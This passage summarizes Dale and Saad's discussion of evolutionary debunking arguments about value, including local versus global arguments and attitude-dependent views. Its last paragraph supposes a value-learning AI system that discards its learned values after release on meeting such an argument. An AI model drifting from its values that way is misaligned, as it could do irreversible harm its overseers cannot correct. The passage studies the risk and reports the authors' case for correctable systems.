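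On what is valuable, the defender can accept the local arguments and reject the global ones. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to revise much of what one believes. Some philosophers also object that global arguments would discredit too many other beliefs. Local arguments can help the defender, who can use them as a principled way to give some desires less weight while keeping the rest.

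She can also argue that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, in which case evolution can't have led those attitudes away from some independent truth. Nobody thinks that evolution has made people wrong about etiquette, because their attitudes determine what good manners are. Dale and Saad find this defence incomplete because the claim that value depends on attitudes is itself a philosophical belief that evolution may have distorted. Particular beliefs about value can also be false on such a view. Suppose that what is right depends on what people would accept after informed reflection. If learning about evolution would then lead them to abandon the belief that wasting food is always wrong, that belief is false.

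These arguments create a practical problem for inverse reinforcement learning. A system might learn people's values correctly, then abandon them when it encounters a debunking argument after its release. Dale and Saad recommend building systems that people can correct and that err toward changing their values too little. A system that wrongly keeps a value can usually be corrected later, whereas a powerful one that wrongly discards a value might do irreversible damage. This policy would protect the widespread desire not to see others suffer, but also the taste for revenge until somebody decided to correct it.
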